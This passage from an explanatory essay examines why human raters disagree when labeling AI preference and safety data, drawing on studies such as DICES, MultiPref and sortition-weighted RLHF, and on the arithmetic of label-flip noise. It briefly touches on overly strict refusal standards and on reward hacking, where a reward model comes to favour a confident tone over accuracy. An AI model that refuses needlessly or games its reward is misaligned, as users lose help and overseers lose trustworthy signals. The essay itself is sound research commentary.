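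The researchers then examined samples of the diverging pairs and listed the likely causes. One pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
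| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from rater error. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they classified the replies instead of asking the raters for their reasons. "Errors" in the table means errors in a reply. There is no category for a rater who misread something, so if a rater misread a pair with one long and one short reply, the resulting disagreement would probably be classified as one about length. Classifying pairs that raters agreed on would show whether differences in length are more common in disputed pairs.

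Rater mistakes alone could also produce this much disagreement. If every pair had a better reply and each of four raters independently failed to pick it 12% of the time, at least one would dissent on 40% of pairs. Mistakes less easily explain cases where raters strongly prefer opposite replies, which happened in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

### A hundred raters for every conversation

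Four raters per item are too few to show whether a split follows social groups. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the US from several age and ethnic groups to judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made that rater's verdict "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work. Of the verdicts from the remaining 104, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

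In-house safety experts also labeled the conversations, and they disagreed with the raters' majority label on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. These experts also define the guidelines for raters, so they may have noticed violations that ordinary people miss. They may also have applied a stricter standard than most people would want.

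*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which raters split by race. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce about four gaps that large among 350 conversations. The example therefore proves little on its own, though the history of lynching gives an obvious reason for the gap.

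Their main analysis is stronger. It covers 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the US and India, and uses a statistical model that separates the effects of individual raters, conversations and groups. Combinations of traits mattered, with strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. A conversation's severity affected raters from every ethnic group, especially Indigenous and South Asian raters. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the result for them is tentative.

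A single demographic trait may be a poor predictor of how someone will judge. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that people who shared only an age group, a gender or an ethnicity weren't notably cohesive, but people who shared some combinations of age and ethnicity were. Average reliability was 0.25.

Homan and colleagues treated frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign of careless work. They inspected each flagged rater's answers before removing anyone, but may still have excluded some people with unusual views.

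### Inferring the rule a rater follows

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to infer why raters disagree using only their labels. A language model checks each conversation for a long list of features, such as a false claim or a change of subject by the chatbot. For each rater, a program searches for simple rules that reproduce their labels, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". A conversation counts as safe unless a rule applies. Comparing a rater's rules with rules fitted to experts' labels shows where the rater differs from the experts.

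The researchers tested the method by telling a language model to treat either weapons or drugs as safe, and the inferred rules correctly showed which one. The rules predicted the labels of five ordinary language models with 71% to 83% accuracy, so the abstract's figure of "more than 80%" is true for only some of the models.

The researchers applied the method to the DICES labels and found three patterns:

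- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even if the chatbot answered safely. They had misunderstood what they were supposed to judge.
- Others marked it unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting or refusing the user. The guidelines left open whether changing the subject was enough.
- Others objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics, which the guidelines didn't cover either.

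Inferred rules can match a person's labels without being the person's reasons. One rule that distinguished college-educated raters required the chatbot to have refused the user, yet Oesterling and colleagues illustrate it with a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. They also used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so some of the rules may reflect careless rating. Oesterling and colleagues say that their method shows what people disagree on but not why. It is best used to suggest what to ask raters about.

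### Telling error, unclear criteria and values apart

A collector can find out more by testing the disputed items directly:

1. Repeat the item some days later. If many raters change their minds, the split comes largely from slips or from people with no settled view.
2. Clarify the rule. The collector writes down the disputed point, then randomly gives new raters either the old or the new rubric. If the split closes only under the new one, the criteria were unclear.
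3. Ask what raters think of the rule, since they may apply it correctly and still object to it.
4. Compare groups. The collector should choose the groups before looking at the labels and confirm any difference on new items, because some groups will differ by chance.

Suppose 100 raters judge the reply that warns against mixing bleach and ammonia, and 40 call it harmful. Two weeks later, 36 of those 40 call it harmful again, so slips explain little of the disagreement. In two new groups of 100 raters, 41 call it harmful under the original rubric, but only 5 do under a revised rubric with an exception for warnings, so the original criteria were unclear. But 30 of the raters with the revised rubric also say that an assistant shouldn't name these mixtures at all. Their labels no longer show this disagreement about values, so the collector would find it only by asking.

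When raters disagree along demographic lines, the pattern suggests a difference in values or experience, though one group may have understood the instructions better. Disagreement that doesn't follow these lines may also be sincere, since people of the same age and ethnicity often disagree. For questions of fact, such as whether a mixture gives off toxic gas, whoever collects the labels should look up the answer before comparing groups.

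### Four ways to combine a split vote

| Method | What it assumes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | There is one right answer, and raters' errors are independent | The size of the minority and its reasons |
| Adjudication | A discussion or a senior rater gets closer to the right answer | Independent views, if people give way to the senior rater |
| Keeping the distribution | The split itself is worth learning | A clear decision, and the difference between a slip and an opinion |
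| Weighting raters | The chosen traits capture the differences that matter | Precision, because a few people may count for a lot |

Majority vote is simple and handles random errors well. For answers with a factual basis, the Dawid–Skene method improves on it by giving reliable raters more weight. Both methods treat minority labels as mistakes. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in the DICES dataset considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority called safe. A model trained on majority labels would not learn that these groups disagreed.

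An adjudicated label depends on who adjudicates. If the DICES experts adjudicated, they would overturn the raters' majority label on about a third of the conversations.

A developer can keep the distribution of votes by training on every individual vote. If three of five raters prefer reply A, the votes train a Bradley–Terry reward model toward a 60% chance that A wins, which is a gap of 0.41 between the two replies' scores. A single majority label would push the gap as high as training allows. But a small panel gives a poor estimate of how divided the population is. Five raters drawn from an evenly divided population will be unanimous about 6% of the time.

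Training reward models on individual votes doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training on all MultiPref votes instead of majority labels made the reward model less confident, lowering its average probability for the chosen reply from 79% to 67% on pairs that raters agreed about. But it didn't help the model identify divisive pairs. Given one divisive pair and one agreed pair, standard reward models identified the divisive one 40% to 49% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. New models that predicted a range of scores for each reply were right 58% to 65% of the time and predicted preferences about as accurately as the standard models.

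Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested rater weighting on the PRISM dataset. They used sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies, to draw 145 of PRISM's 1,394 raters. The panel roughly matched US adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. They trained one model only on the panel's ratings and another on everyone's, weighting each rater by their chance of selection for the panel.

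An AI judge compared the models' answers to 3,000 questions, using 75 principles that about 1,000 broadly representative US adults had helped to write. The panel's model beat the model trained on all raters without weights in 61.8% of comparisons, although the panel's model had a tenth of the data. The weighted model beat the unweighted one in only 52.0%.

The difference between these results is puzzling because the weights reproduce the average of all the panels the lottery could draw, so both models were meant to represent the same population. If representativeness explained the panel's success, the weighted model should have gained more. The researchers drew only one panel for the main test, and it may by chance have contained raters whose views suited the principles. Only 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's US group. Training on several panels would show how much the result depends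 on the draw.

Weighting ratings to match a population can also let the majority outvote the people most affected. At the rates Homan and colleagues report, 53% of a group with equal numbers of Black and White people would call the lynching conversation unsafe. With five White people for every Black person, the share would fall to 42%, and the majority label would change to "safe".

### What the raters are for

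Whether that change is a correction or a mistake depends on the raters' role. Each of the three roles that Coyne distinguishes calls for different raters, checks and ways of combining labels. Take the 60–40 vote on the warning about bleach:

| Role | Who should rate | How to settle the 60–40 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who reliably predict the designers' answers | The designers decide, and may overrule all 100 raters |
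| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | The best-supported answer wins, with more weight for better raters |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Record that 40% object |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | The panel's vote binds the developer under a rule agreed beforehand |

The argument for extending the designers' judgment is about responsibility. A company that decides what its assistant may say can publish the rule, apply it consistently and answer for the harm it causes, and it can't blame the raters. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk, at least in matters of style. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, and its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The drawback is that a few people then decide for everyone who uses the product.

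Ratings are useful as evidence because raters know things that designers don't, and independent errors largely cancel out in a big group. People who have experienced a kind of harm may also recognize it when others don't, which is a reason to take the Black raters' judgment of the lynching conversation seriously even if they are outnumbered. When ratings are used as evidence, varied experience on the panel matters more than matching the population's exact proportions. Ratings can't serve as evidence when a question has no factual answer and isn't about what the public thinks.

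The case for giving a panel authority is strongest when reasonable people disagree and no fact can settle the matter. The designers' opinion is then no better than anyone else's, and the decision may affect millions of people. A random panel gives everyone a fair chance of a say. Coyne would use one to decide whether an assistant should state who won the 2020 US election. The result is a fact, but people can disagree about whether the assistant should state it. An ordinary pool of paid raters doesn't have this authority. The panel has to be representative, and the developer has to agree in advance to accept its decisions.

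Coyne also warns against mixing the roles. A company that dismisses raters for disagreeing with its researchers but presents the remaining labels as the public's view seems to shift responsibility for harm to the raters while keeping control.

Coyne therefore recommends separate labels for separate questions. Experts could judge whether a reply is accurate, a representative sample of people could judge whether it is offensive, and the designers could judge whether its tone suits the product. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each label counts when the labels conflict.

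### What label errors do to a trained model

Suppose reply A would win 75% of comparisons if raters made no mistakes, but raters randomly press the wrong button 10% of the time. A's observed win rate is then 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70%, and the estimated score gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85.

| Random flips | Observed win rate | Estimated score gap | Comparisons needed to identify the winner |
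|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 | baseline |
| 10% | 70% | 0.85 | about 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 65% | 0.62 | about 2.8 times as many |
| 30% | 60% | 0.41 | about 6.3 times as many |

The better reply still wins in every row, so random flips make preferences look weaker without reversing them. More data helps to identify the winner but doesn't restore the gap. A developer who knows the flip rate can calculate the true win rate:

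true win rate = (observed win rate − flip rate) / (1 − 2 × flip rate)

For the second row, that is (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.75. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same correction for direct preference optimization, the method that needs no reward model. The penalty for each label becomes:

[(1 − flip rate) × penalty for the label as given − flip rate × penalty for the reversed label] / (1 − 2 × flip rate)

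At a flip rate of 50%, the formula divides by zero, because the labels contain no information.

Estimates of the flip rate vary widely. The guide gives a range of 5% to 20% for most real data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless project. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that conflicted with its model's output, which made up 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries. Language models trained on the changed labels had higher win rates than those trained on the originals. The researchers infer that they corrected more errors than they introduced. But a higher win rate shows only that the evaluator preferred the results, so they may also have replaced some sincere minority preferences.

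The correction formula carries the same risk. If 70% of people sincerely prefer A and 30% prefer B, a developer who assumes a flip rate of 30% will calculate a true win rate of 100% for A, because the formula treats the minority's sincere preferences as errors.

Several recent experiments deliberately reversed labels to see how training copes:

- *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a set of safety preferences at random and tested on unaltered labels. Every method got worse as the share rose. Plain direct preference optimization was highly sensitive, and methods that apply one correction to all labels declined more slowly.
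- *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made some comparisons more likely to be reversed than others, which is more realistic. Plain training again declined quickly, and a method that estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison did best.
- *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) added errors to labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. As errors increased, the trained models' replies won less often, while accuracy on test comparisons fell slightly in one version and rose slightly in another. Developers should therefore also check the replies that a model writes.

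Randomly reversing labels doesn't simulate real disagreement well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses random reversals to represent labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory", but subjective labels aren't reversed labels. Methods that pass such tests can handle accidental errors, but they may still handle differences in values badly and systematic errors even worse.

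Suppose model A is more accurate and should win 55% of comparisons against model B, which sounds more confident. Raters might choose wrongly in 10% of comparisons, either through random slips or always because B's tone misleads them.

| Errors in 10% of comparisons | A's observed win rate | 95% range with 100 comparisons | 95% range with 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 44% to 64% | 53% to 55% |
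| Always in B's favor | 45% | 35% to 55% | 44% to 46% |

With 100 comparisons, neither result is conclusive. With 10,000, the collector correctly identifies A as better in the first case and confidently picks the wrong model in the second. A reward model trained on the second set would learn to favor B's tone. To prevent this, the collector would have to spend part of the budget on fact-checking a sample of the replies.
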